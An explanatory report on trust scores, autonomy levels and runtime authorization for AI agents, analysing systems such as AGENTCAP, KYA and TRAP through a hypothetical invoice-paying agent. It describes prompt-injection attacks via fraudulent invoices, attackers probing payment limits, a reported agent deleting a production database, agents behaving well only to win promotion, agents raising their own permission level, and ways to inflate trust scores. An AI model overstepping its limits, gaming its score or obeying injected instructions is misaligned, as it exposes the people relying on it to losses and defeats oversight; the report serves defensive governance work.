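For simplicity, the calculation assumes that clerks never make mistakes. If clerks would let through 0.2% of wrong payments, only the agent's additional errors count against it, and the first limit rises from €1,070 to about €1,460. The calculation also assumes that lost money is never recovered. If the bank can usually recover half of it, the limit doubles. Finally, the calculation treats one loss of €50,000 as no worse than a hundred losses of €500, which would be unsafe for a small company.

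A more serious problem arises when an attacker chooses the payment. The 0.75% applies to invoices from ordinary suppliers. A fraudster chooses the wording, the bank account and the amount, so the relevant probability is the chance that the prompt injection works. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent running GPT-5.4 in 33% of cases on one benchmark. At that rate, a fraudulent invoice for €1,060 carries an expected loss of about €350, but the policy engine would calculate just under €8 and approve it.

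The attacker can also find the limit by trial and error, stay just below it and send more invoices. A better estimate of p from past payments would not help much, but a cap on the agent's total weekly payments to new bank accounts would limit the damage whatever the value of p.

### Dividing trust by risk

A score could respond to such an attack if it measured the agent's current situation as well as its record. Shi and colleagues propose to calculate a "safety margin ratio" before every action:

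SMR = T / R

T is the product of five values between 0 and 1 that measure how reliable the source of the agent's information is, how confident the model is, how consistent its conclusions are, how trustworthy the tool is and how safe the tool's output is likely to be. R is the largest of three values that measure how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. Because R is the largest value and not an average, an irreversible action counts as dangerous even if it touches no confidential data.

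The agent proceeds if the ratio reaches an upper threshold. The system blocks the action if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and asks the user if it is in between. Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of R, which measures only the possible impact. The ratio is therefore not an expected loss, and a company cannot derive the thresholds from its costs as it can with the €8.

Their main worked case is the Doubao AI Phone, a handset with a built-in agent. In December 2025, platforms including WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze users' accounts because the agent tapped the screen faster than any human could while trying to buy tickets. Shi and colleagues assign 1.0 to the user's clear instruction, 0.9 to the agent's intention, 0.2 to the inhuman tapping and 0.9 to the risk:

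(1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2

This ratio is far below the threshold of 1.2, so the system blocks the action. At a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust would give a ratio of only 1.11, so an agent that tapped at a human pace could not have proceeded without asking the user either. In this example, trust could only affect whether the system asked the user or blocked the action.

The ratio has a similar problem with invoices. Suppose the company gives 0.5 to documents from outside, 0.95 to each of the other four trust values and 0.9 to the risk of a payment. The ratio is 0.45, and the system refuses both honest and fraudulent invoices, because both come from outside by the same route. Giving outside documents a higher value would raise the ratio for both. To separate them, the policy engine would need information about this bank account.

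### The undecidability argument

Shi and colleagues argue that organisations need a changing measure of trust because fixed permissions cannot govern agents at all. They base this on their proof that no checker can predict, for every possible agent, whether it will attempt a forbidden action. The proof uses an agent instructed to run a program and delete the system's files if the program finishes. A perfect checker's prediction about this agent would show whether the program ever finishes, so the checker could solve the halting problem.

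But an enforcement point can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, whether or not the program finishes, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

In a second argument, Shi and colleagues extend the claim to checks that take context into account. A request to list the files in a folder looks harmless but may be preparation for deleting them, so they argue that judging one step properly would require predicting all the later ones. But the deletion is also a step, and it has to pass the same enforcement point. If undecidability defeated permissions, it would also defeat trust scores, since no score can predict every agent's behaviour.

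An agent can still misuse the actions it is permitted to take. It may have good reasons to read customer files and to send email, yet it should not email the files to a stranger. A list of permitted actions is too coarse to catch this or the fraudulent invoice. The policy engine has to examine which actions an agent combines and where the details of each request came from.

### AGENTCAP: trust as one of seven conditions

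Suresh and Gao built AGENTCAP to make such checks. It stands between an agent and its tools, and for each tool call the agent must state a purpose. AGENTCAP approves the call only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The system has not already isolated the agent because of earlier behaviour.
2. The tool corresponds to an entry in the catalogue of permitted capabilities.
3. Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
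4. The stated purpose is one that the policy permits for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the capability's threshold.
6. The agent already holds the permissions that must come first. For example, it must have permission to check the balance before it can send money.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

If the call passes, AGENTCAP issues a signed token for that action, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and can be used for only one call.

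The third condition does the most to stop the fraudulent invoice. If the company marks its supplier records as trusted and incoming invoices as untrusted, AGENTCAP will refuse a payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice, but allow it if the supplier records also contain that number. An honest supplier that has just changed banks would have to wait until someone updated the records, which is probably what the company wants.

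Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 949 cases that combine a task with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases, and they added 51 cases without an attack. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without AGENTCAP. They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and did not change them once testing began.

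| | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Change in tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | −2.0 points |

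Successful attacks fell sharply in every row. Performance dropped mostly in ordinary work, where GPT-5.4 lost 7.2 points on AgentDojo. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, including the apparent gain for GPT-4o under attack.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others exploited mistakes in the policy, which left a detail unprotected or failed to mark a source as untrusted. A company writing its own policy would make some mistakes too, and would have a harder job than Suresh and Gao, who could read the benchmarks' full lists of tools and tasks before writing a rule. Their attackers also did not adapt to the defence. Zero successes in 949 cases would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%, but that calculation does not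 apply to an attacker who studies the policy and looks for a gap.

Suresh and Gao never ran the benchmarks with the fifth condition, the trust score, switched off, so the results don't establish whether the score stopped any attack that the other six conditions would have missed. They did test 23 configurations of the score's settings. The system isolated a misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies and approved the one legitimate request in each trial. These trials measure how quickly the score reacts, but one legitimate request per trial is weak evidence that the score doesn't block legitimate work.

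The rule for updating the score is simple enough to check by hand. A score t changes as follows:

- after a normal outcome, t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
- after an anomaly, t becomes 0.7 × t

An agent starts with a trust score of 0.80. A refusal under any of the seven conditions counts as an anomaly, and so does a completed call that the surrounding system marks as abnormal. One anomaly lowers the score to 0.56, a second to 0.39 and a third to 0.27. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to make changes after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

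Under the sample banking policy, even one anomaly is serious, because sending money requires a score of at least 0.80. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so after n of them the score is

1 − 0.44 × 0.99^n

The agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.80. It isn't allowed to pay invoices, so the outcomes would have to come from other actions, such as checking balances. But 79 correct balance checks are poor evidence that an agent will pay the right supplier.

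The score is also not a probability of success. An agent with an anomaly rate of 0.5%, the invoice agent's observed error rate, would have an average score of about 0.87 in the long run. A new agent starts at 0.80, the minimum for sending money, and the sample policy limits the number of calls but not the amount. The expected-loss calculation would limit that agent to €16. Suresh and Gao's score is best understood as an alarm for repeated suspicious requests, and an uncalibrated number may be good enough for that.

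An alarm that reacts this strongly can stop the company's payments even when no money has been stolen. If three fraudulent invoices each lead the agent to make a request that AGENTCAP refuses, the agent loses all its permissions.

### One refusal against a combined score

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, give a score more power, but let certain checks override it. Their system follows the NIST design and uses AI agents to make the access decisions. Three core assessors examine identity, digital certificates and signs of attack. If any of them refuses, the request fails immediately. Otherwise up to five supporting assessors examine matters such as the state of the device and recent activity, and the policy engine combines all the answers:

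T = Σ(c × s) / Σc

where s is each assessor's trust score for the request and c is its stated confidence. The request succeeds if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.70 in an area of low sensitivity and 0.85 in one of high sensitivity.

One test case shows why the override matters. In a simulated military network, a drone requested access with a copied certificate. The certificate assessor found it valid and gave a score of 1.0 with confidence 0.85. The identity assessor detected that another session was already using the certificate, and refused with a score of 0 and confidence 0.60. The system blocked the drone at once. Without the override, if three of the supporting assessors had each given 1.0 with confidence 0.95, the combined score would have been 0.86, enough for the drone to enter even the high-sensitivity area.

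Roy and colleagues state that a compromised assessor can block access but can never grant it alone. This holds only if another assessor notices the problem. In the drone case, only the identity assessor objected, so an attacker who corrupted it could have removed the only refusal. All the assessors also ran on the same model, Llama 3.1, so a text that deceives one may deceive the others. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection or any other attack on the assessors.

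They compared their system with a program that applied the same policies as fixed rules. On 160 artificial requests, half of which the system should have refused, the AI assessors were right 95% of the time, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. The fixed rules made no mistakes and took 0.7 milliseconds on a sample request, whereas the assessors took between 45 and 134 seconds per request on a machine without a graphics processor. Better hardware would narrow that gap, though probably not to milliseconds.

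The perfect result for fixed rules is less impressive than it sounds, because the forbidden requests had faults that rules can easily list, such as an outdated patch or a failed login check. Roy and colleagues argue that AI assessors would handle threats that no rule anticipates better, adapt faster when policies change and explain their decisions. The first claim matters most, but the 160 requests included no such threat. As it stands, the comparison shows that a company should not use a model's judgement for checks it can write as rules.

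### Letting the score decide, or only restrict

The argument for letting a score decide is that people cannot write rules for every situation in advance. JASON found that people work around a system that refuses too much, and the exceptions they improvise may be less safe than exceptions based on measurement. A score can also combine signals that are each too weak to justify a refusal, such as an unusual hour and an unusual amount. Fixed rules can contain their writers' mistakes, such as a policy that lets the invoice agent pay any account, including the fraudster's.

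Whether this works depends on how well scores separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Its own method, which scores the risk of tool calls, missed 3.9% of risky cases and flagged 36.7% of harmless ones, both the lowest shares in the comparison. At the same false-alarm rate, the system would flag about 147 of the company's 400 invoices. Refusing them would make the agent much less useful, but if the system sent them to the finance manager, she would soon be approving them out of habit.

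Such figures vary a lot with the test. In the same comparison, Progent, a system that restricts agents' tool calls through programmable rules, missed 46.5% of risky cases. Suresh and Gao, using the same benchmark and model, found that about as few attacks succeeded against Progent as against AGENTCAP. The two measures differ, since an attack that a defence misses may still fail, and the policies may have differed too. One benchmark table is therefore not enough for a company to choose between scores and rules.

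Some designs give an agent's trustworthiness only a small part in the decision. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, combines six dimensions into a risk score, including the trust level of the agent and its workspace, the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of the target and evidence of injection. This avoids relying on the agent's reputation, but low risk on one dimension could still offset high risk on another.

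*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a division of labour. Fixed checks enforce the limits that the organisation will never trade away, such as a ban on sending personal data outside without explicit approval. The score then determines whether an action that the rules already permit needs a human's approval or closer logging. The policy engine allows a request without approval only if both tests are passed:

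allow = (all fixed rules hold) and (score ≥ threshold)

The strongest reason to use the score only to restrict access is that a score that is too high then can't give the agent more access than the rules permit. If access depended on the score alone, the same error could open everything. A score that is too low causes delay in both designs. The company has good reason to accept some extra delay, because the invoice agent's score is still uncertain after 400 payments, and that many payments provide little evidence about fraud. The arrangement still depends on good rules, and it doesn't help when users need exceptions that nobody has written down. Those requests should go to a person, because a high score is no evidence that an exception is justified.

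For the invoice agent, the fixed rules would require the bank account to match the supplier records and cap the total the agent can pay in a week. Within those rules, the score would set the largest payment that can go through without a clerk. On the cautious estimate, that limit is €510, so the €640 payment goes to a clerk even though it breaks no rule. If the vendor replaces the model and the company carries over none of the old record, the limit drops to €16 and nearly every invoice goes to a clerk, but the bank account check doesn't change.

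## Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy over time

The policy engine can apply the €510 limit to an invoice in milliseconds, but someone at the company had to choose that limit and will have to review it as the agent's record grows. If the agent makes another 1,000 payments at the same error rate, 7 of its 1,400 payments will have been wrong. The cautious estimate of its error rate would then fall from 1.57% to 0.94%, and the limit could rise to about €850.

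Choosing the limit is a governance decision about how much authority the agent holds from day to day, who approves it and what would suspend it. Allowing or refusing the €640 payment is a decision on one request, made under the limit in force at the time. A wrong decision on one request costs the company at most that payment, but a limit that is too high affects every payment until someone notices.

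Governance decisions also depend on facts unrelated to an agent's record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates an AI system twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets the highest permission level the system can receive. Reviewers then choose a level based on the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable.

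ExxonMobil holds two of its systems one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data and can start jobs to fill them. It could run the whole process alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad job can corrupt data that other systems use. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field reports and only gives advice, because its answers are hard to verify and nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no performance figures for either system, but they point out that better tools for undoing mistakes could justify a higher level for the data system even if the agent stayed the same. A score computed only from the agent's record would not reflect an improvement in those tools.

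Governments also advise limiting an agent's authority in advance and extending it gradually. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and tools and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA and its partner agencies released in May, calls for continuing oversight after deployment. According to the security association ASIS International, it also advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

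Users often raise an agent's authority without any review. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" has made a governance decision, although it probably feels like approving one request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either clicked that option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

### Promotion from Intern to Principal

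*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), published by an industry association for computer security, turns promotion into a formal procedure. It names its four autonomy levels after jobs:

- An Intern may read data and report on it.
- A Junior may also propose actions, and carries them out only after a person approves.
- A Senior acts alone within set limits and notifies people afterwards.
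- A Principal runs a whole area of work and passes only unusual cases to people.

An agent has to pass five gates to move up: performance, security, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. The main requirements are these:

| | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the level below | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | no minimum | over 95% | over 99% |
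| Availability | over 99% | over 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Security checks | vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | also penetration testing | also adversarial testing |
| Business value | measures of success, with a baseline | also return on investment | also return on investment |
| Critical incidents at the level below | none | none | none |
| Signatures | technical owner, business owner | also security team | also security team and risk committee |

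An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal, and any significant incident after that leads to automatic demotion.

The gates prevent an agent from gaining wide access after one good demonstration, and the signatures record who agreed to each step. The accuracy figures are harder to defend. For an invoice agent that is right 95% of the time, only payments below €160 are worth automating. At 99%, the limit is €800. Whether a 95% agent is ready to act alone therefore depends on the size of its payments, which is not part of the accuracy gate. The framework puts transaction limits on Seniors, but the company has to work out the amounts.

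A minimum time at each level doesn't guarantee much evidence either. If an agent makes only 50 payments in its eight weeks as a Senior, with no critical incident, its true rate of critical errors could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. A company should therefore require a minimum number of relevant actions as well as weeks. Even a long record can't rule out that an agent is behaving well just to be promoted.

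The timing of the security checks is also questionable. A Senior agent already acts without approval, but the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. The invoice agent could therefore pay suppliers without approval before anyone has tested it with a fraudulent invoice, unless the earlier penetration test included one.

A Junior agent's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that people accept, so the 95% accuracy gate depends on reviewers checking those recommendations properly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An agent whose reviewers approved its recommendations at that rate would pass the gate almost regardless of its quality.

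The published evidence for the framework is an account of one unnamed healthcare IT team. The team's agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then became a Junior, and staff approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The account stops before the agent was allowed to act alone, which is when the risk begins. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the account, also runs a company that sells help with the framework.

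### A level for each task

A single autonomy level for the whole agent is often too crude. The invoice agent may be ready to pay regular suppliers on its own but not to handle a change of bank details. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) sets a separate level for each skill and stores it in a file with a signed history of every change. No AI agent can write to the field that records a level. Without that rule, an agent with permission to edit its own settings could raise its own level.

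Demotion can be equally specific. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running computer networks that lowers an agent's level only for the category of incident in which it has failed too often. If people repeatedly override the agent, the system starts a review. But with separate levels, each one rests on less evidence. The invoice agent has made only five payments above €10,000, too few to justify promotion for large invoices.

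Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an exact promotion rule for each skill. They divide the agent's work into equal batches and calculate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. For promotion after batch t, three conditions must hold:

- ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3), so the agent needs fewer corrections than it did three batches earlier
- ρ(t) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest correction rate the company accepts
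- a person has authorised the promotion, and the system has a record of it

If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. The agent is automatically demoted when its correction rate gets too high or it encounters work that is too unfamiliar. To regain its level, it must meet all the conditions again, including getting new authorisation from a human.

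Under this rule, an agent that has never needed a correction can't be promoted, because the first condition requires improvement and its correction rate is already zero. Dropping that condition for agents already below τ would fix this. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to find out. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's advice and did not test the promotion rule.

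### KYA: a score for how much harm an agent could do

A promotion gate checks whether an agent has earned more authority, but it is also useful to know how much harm the agent could do with it. *KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that estimates that potential harm from the agent's tools, data and supervision.

KYA gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, with medium risk starting at 30, high at 60 and critical at 85. By default, an agent in the critical band needs explicit approval. Every agent starts with 5 points and gets more for features that make mistakes more serious, such as 20 for handling financial data and 30 for working without human supervision. Certain dangerous combinations of these features then multiply the total by at most 2.

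Quadri's main example is a hypothetical bank that uses four agents to process loans:

| Agent | Risk score | Band | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk review | 77 | high | can override decisions, handles financial data |
| Loan triage | 61 | high | delegates to the risk review agent |
| Document verification | 42 | medium | third-party software, handles personal data |
| Sanctions screening | 34 | medium | can only read, but uses a sensitive sanctions list |

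The triage agent coordinates the other three and has no administrative tools. On its own it would score 53, which is medium. KYA adds 8 points because the triage agent delegates to a high-risk agent, which moves it into the high band. Without such an addition, a company could make an agent look safer by moving its dangerous tools to a second agent that the first one controls.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design pattern from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is stricter about delegation. It gives each action the lowest autonomy level in the delegation chain, so an agent can't gain authority by passing work to a more trusted one.

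Anyone who signs for an agent should be able to recalculate its score, but the risk review agent's score of 77 is difficult to reproduce. Quadri lists the score's components twice, once with the agent working unsupervised and once with a person supervising part of its work. With the base score and the multiplier of 1.25, the first list gives about 91 and the second about 74. Only 91 is critical, so the discrepancy affects whether the agent needs explicit approval.

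KYA also keeps a separate trust score with the opposite scale, where higher is better and 77 would be a good result. The score starts at 50 and drops 3 points for each attempt to use a forbidden tool. A coordinating agent can also lose points for attempts by the agents it directs. After four such attempts its score is 38, which KYA labels "risky", and after twelve it is 14, or "blocked".

Local teams can make KYA's policy stricter than the platform's defaults, but not looser. They can increase the points for a risk or lower the score at which an agent counts as critical. Recommendations from outside can also only tighten the policy. In Quadri's example, the software's vendor recommends a higher weight for sanctions data after another bank suffers a sanctions failure. KYA checks that the recommendation is validly signed, has not expired and tightens the policy, then waits for the risk officer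 at the bank using KYA to approve it. The higher weight raises the sanctions agent's score from 34 to 38.

This rule stops a team under deadline pressure from loosening the policy to get its agent approved. Only platform administrators can lower a default, so the team also cannot correct one that is too strict for its work. Some defaults are probably too strict, because Quadri based them on published guidance, attack tests and expert judgement and has not calibrated them against real incidents.

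To check the weights, Quadri reconstructed a coding agent from the software company Replit that had deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. The reconstructed agent scored 91. One case chosen after the event does not show how many harmless agents would score as high, and Quadri does not claim that KYA would have prevented the deletion.

KYA scores what an agent could do, so a promotion usually raises the score. Before promoting an agent, a company could calculate the score it would have afterward and require signatures from more senior people if that score is higher.

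### Slow promotion and immediate restriction

Reviews that take weeks are too slow for an agent that starts failing this afternoon. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule that changes an agent's level automatically, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). At regular intervals it calculates a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

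T is the current estimate of trust, S is how stable the agent's behaviour is and R is the risk of the situation, all between 0 and 1. Each range of readiness corresponds to one of six levels:

| Readiness | Level |
|---|---|
| below 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 to below 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.35 to below 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.50 to below 0.65 | 3 |
| 0.65 to below 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.80 or more | 5 |

The agent's actual level can differ from the one in the table, because TRAP changes it only under these rules:

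1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, TRAP immediately lowers the agent to the level that matches its new readiness. An agent already at or below that level stays where it is.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current range, TRAP counts one point towards promotion. After three such intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level and the count restarts.
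3. In all other cases the level stays the same and the count restarts.

An agent at level 3 therefore needs three consecutive readings of 0.70 or more to reach level 4. If its readiness drops from 0.60 to 0.24 in one interval, the agent goes straight to level 1. If readiness then returns to 0.60, the agent needs six intervals to get back to level 3.

No agent can earn promotion to level 5, because it requires a readiness of 0.85 and these weights limit readiness to 0.80, even with perfect trust and stability and no risk. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds rather than fitting them to data.

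The test of TRAP used 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long, in which conditions worsen at interval 40 and begin to recover at interval 60. A random-number generator, not a real agent, produced the trust, stability and risk values, and the autonomy levels carry no actual permissions. The main comparison was with a symmetric rule, which waits for three consecutive readings before lowering a level as well as before raising one.

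| Average result, in intervals | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline: delay before restriction | 0 | 2 |
| Sudden decline: delay from start of recovery to first promotion | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Sudden decline: time with excess authority, out of 20 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Decline spread over 5 intervals: excess authority, out of 20 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Decline spread over 10 intervals: excess authority, out of 20 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
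| Decline spread over 20 intervals: excess authority, out of 20 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

"Excess authority" means that the agent's level is higher than the one its readiness supports.

After a sudden decline, TRAP restricts the agent at once, as intended, so the agent has too much authority for less than one interval on average.

The faster recovery is less impressive because the measure records the first promotion, not the return to the original level. When readiness falls just below 0.20, TRAP cuts the agent to level 0, but the symmetric rule leaves it at level 1 unless readiness stays below 0.15. The first promotion requires a readiness of 0.25 from level 0 and 0.40 from level 1, so an agent that has fallen further can get its first promotion sooner. This probably explains much of the difference, since TRAP was faster in only 34 of the 99 histories in which both rules promoted the agent, and equally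 fast in the other 65. TRAP also granted 55.5% of its promotions during recovery while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

### When readiness falls slowly

TRAP restricts an agent only when readiness falls quickly. Suppose readiness falls from 0.60 to 0.24 in steps of 0.09:

| Interval | Readiness | Level that readiness supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
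|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No single drop exceeds 0.10, so TRAP never restricts the agent. The agent would keep level 3 even if its readiness kept falling to zero at this rate. But an agent whose readiness dropped from 0.60 to 0.49 in one interval would be cut to level 2 and have less authority than the agent at 0.24.

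TRAP gave almost no protection in the simulations with a gradual decline. A policy that never changed the agent's level left it with excess authority for 15.4 to 19.1 of the 20 intervals, and TRAP did about the same. This weakness matters because many real problems develop slowly. For example, an invoice agent might get worse as suppliers change their formats and its records go out of date.

An obvious remedy is to keep the rule for sudden drops and also lower the level whenever readiness falls below the agent's current range. In the example, the agent would fall to level 2 when its readiness was 0.42 and to level 1 when it was 0.33. Shihab and colleagues suggest such a combination but have not tested it.

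AWS's pattern already changes an agent's access based on the level of its score. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and assigns it to one of four tiers. Full access starts at 91, and an agent loses it when its score falls to that boundary, however slowly. To stop agents from switching back and forth between tiers, promotion requires a score five points above the boundary throughout the 50 actions.

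A score averaged over 50 actions reacts slowly to a sudden failure, though. If an agent with a score of 96 starts taking actions that score only 50, a plain average takes six actions to reach 91, and six wrong payments could be expensive. AWS therefore also demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or the system detects prompt injection. The combination seems sensible, but AWS reports no results from using it.

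Demoting an agent also has to invalidate any unused approvals that the policy engine has already issued. Suppose the engine approves a batch of payments in the morning for release in the evening, and the agent loses its authority at noon. If the enforcement point checks only that each payment has an approval, the whole batch still goes out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) solves this by numbering periods of authority. A restriction starts a new period, and the enforcement point rejects approvals from earlier ones. In a test, the enforcement point rejected an old approval presented to it directly, but the test did not include a delayed queue like the one in this example.

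### Same condition, different authority

Under TRAP, two agents with the same scores can hold different autonomy levels because an agent's level also depends on its history. Suppose both have trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536. An agent that has risen to level 2 stays there, because promotion to level 3 requires 0.55. An agent that reached level 3 earlier, and whose readiness has since fallen from 0.60, stays at level 3. The difference lasts as long as their readiness stays at 0.536.

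Shihab and colleagues report larger differences in an earlier experiment with specially constructed histories, in which agents in the same condition ended up three levels apart in all 50 conditions tested. Gaps that wide may not last, because if readiness stayed at 0.536, TRAP would raise an agent from level 0 to level 2 within six intervals, but no further.

Some dependence on history is useful. Without it, an agent whose readiness hovered around 0.50 would keep switching between levels 2 and 3, and the people who work with it could not plan. History can also be evidence, since an agent that failed last week warrants more caution than one that has been steady for months, even if their current readings are identical.

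However, TRAP can apply history in the wrong direction. In the example, the agent that is getting worse has more authority than the one that is improving. A rule that used history as evidence would give the improving agent more authority, or at least treat the two equally.

The fairness of the difference matters mainly to the people who rely on the agents. If two departments use the same agent in the same condition but only one has to approve every payment, the other saves staff time for no visible reason. The company can defend this if an earlier failure still helps predict the agent's future behaviour, but not if the difference is just left over from an old reading. Shihab and colleagues suggest letting inherited levels fade during stable periods, which would limit how long such differences last, but they have not tested this either.

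### What a board should see

A company with a hundred agents can't expect its directors to read a hundred records, so they will probably get a summary. An average is a bad summary because it can hide an agent that is failing badly. If 99 agents have a trust score of 0.95 and one has 0.10, the average is 0.94, the same figure the directors would see if every agent scored 0.94.

Weighting the average by the value of payments doesn't reliably solve this. If the failing agent handles 40% of the money, the weighted average falls to 0.61, and the directors will notice. If it handles 1%, the average is back at 0.94, even if the same agent can delete the customer database.

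Some of the 99 agents with good scores may also have too much authority. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.95 justifies automatic payments only up to €160. An agent with that score and permission to pay €500 is a bigger problem than an agent that scores 0.10 but can only read public web pages. The directors therefore need a list of the agents that have more authority than their scores justify. For each agent, the list should give the possible loss, the amount of evidence behind the score, how long the agent has had too much authority and who approved that authority.

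Reports that combine several systems must also state what each number means. A score of 77 is high risk in KYA, but in AWS's pattern it puts an agent in the second-highest tier, called "Trusted", so an average of the two would be meaningless. Reports should also show an agent's current score next to its level, because under TRAP the level may reflect a condition the agent was in long ago.

### Who sets the thresholds and signs

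A threshold reflects how much loss the company will accept, so the person responsible for that loss should set it. For the invoice agent, that is the finance director. The team that runs the agent has a reason to prefer a lenient threshold, and a vendor doesn't know the company's costs. Security staff should set the fixed rules, such as the check on bank accounts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Singapore's framework similarly recommends dividing responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams.

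When an agent is promoted, the technical owner should sign that the evidence is correct, and the business owner should sign that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance adds the security team's signature for promotion to Senior. This is the right point to add it for an agent that handles money, because the agent begins to act alone at that level.

Existing designs differ on whether a person must sign off on a promotion. TRAP promotes an agent automatically after three good readings and AWS's pattern does so after 50 good actions, whereas Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion. If every small change needed a signature, people would soon approve changes out of habit, which signatures are supposed to prevent. But with no signatures, an error in the score could give an agent any amount of authority.

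A fixed ceiling avoids both problems. The finance director could sign for a maximum payment of €850, and the agent's actual limit could then rise and fall with its score up to that amount. Going above €850 would require a new signature.

The ceiling has to apply to everything the agent can do in combination. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) shows that a series of individually permissible changes can add up to more authority than anyone approved. In its example, an agent adds a piece of software and then edits a configuration file, and together the two changes open a network connection. For the invoice agent, permission to edit supplier records may look harmless, but together with permission to pay invoices it lets the agent pay anyone.

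Demotion should not need a signature, because an unnecessary demotion costs the company €8 of staff time per invoice, while a missed one can cost the full amount of every wrong payment. Restoring authority should need one, because someone should first find out what went wrong. AGENTCAP's score recovers after enough normal outcomes, whether or not anyone has investigated. If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent invoice on a Friday evening, the software should cut its limit to zero, and any clerk on duty should be able to do the same. Raising the limit again on Monday should require the finance director's signature and a written explanation of the failure.

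## How trust scores are manipulated

When a trust score sets an agent's payment limit, anyone who can raise the score can profit from it. Under the expected-loss rule, a new invoice agent may pay invoices up to €16, and each recorded success raises the limit by €8 as long as there are no failures. A thousand fake successes would raise it to €8,016. If each fake record costs an attacker one cent, the attack costs €10, and a single fraudulent invoice at the new limit would bring in about 800 times that amount.

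Other people have milder motives. A vendor wants its agent to reach the score customers require, and the department that runs the agent wants fewer payments to wait for a clerk. An AI model can itself produce misleading signals if its training or instructions reward it for getting more work.

Research on reputation in online markets and file-sharing networks goes back more than two decades, according to *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on reputation among debating AI agents. The main attacks from that research also work on scores for AI agents:

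- In a Sybil attack, one person controls many identities that look independent and uses them to rate an agent.
- Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one.
- In build-up and defection, an agent behaves well until it has enough authority to make cheating worthwhile. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this oscillation, since the agent may do it repeatedly.
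- An agent borrows standing when it gets a more trusted agent to act for it, or when its operator takes over a trusted identity.
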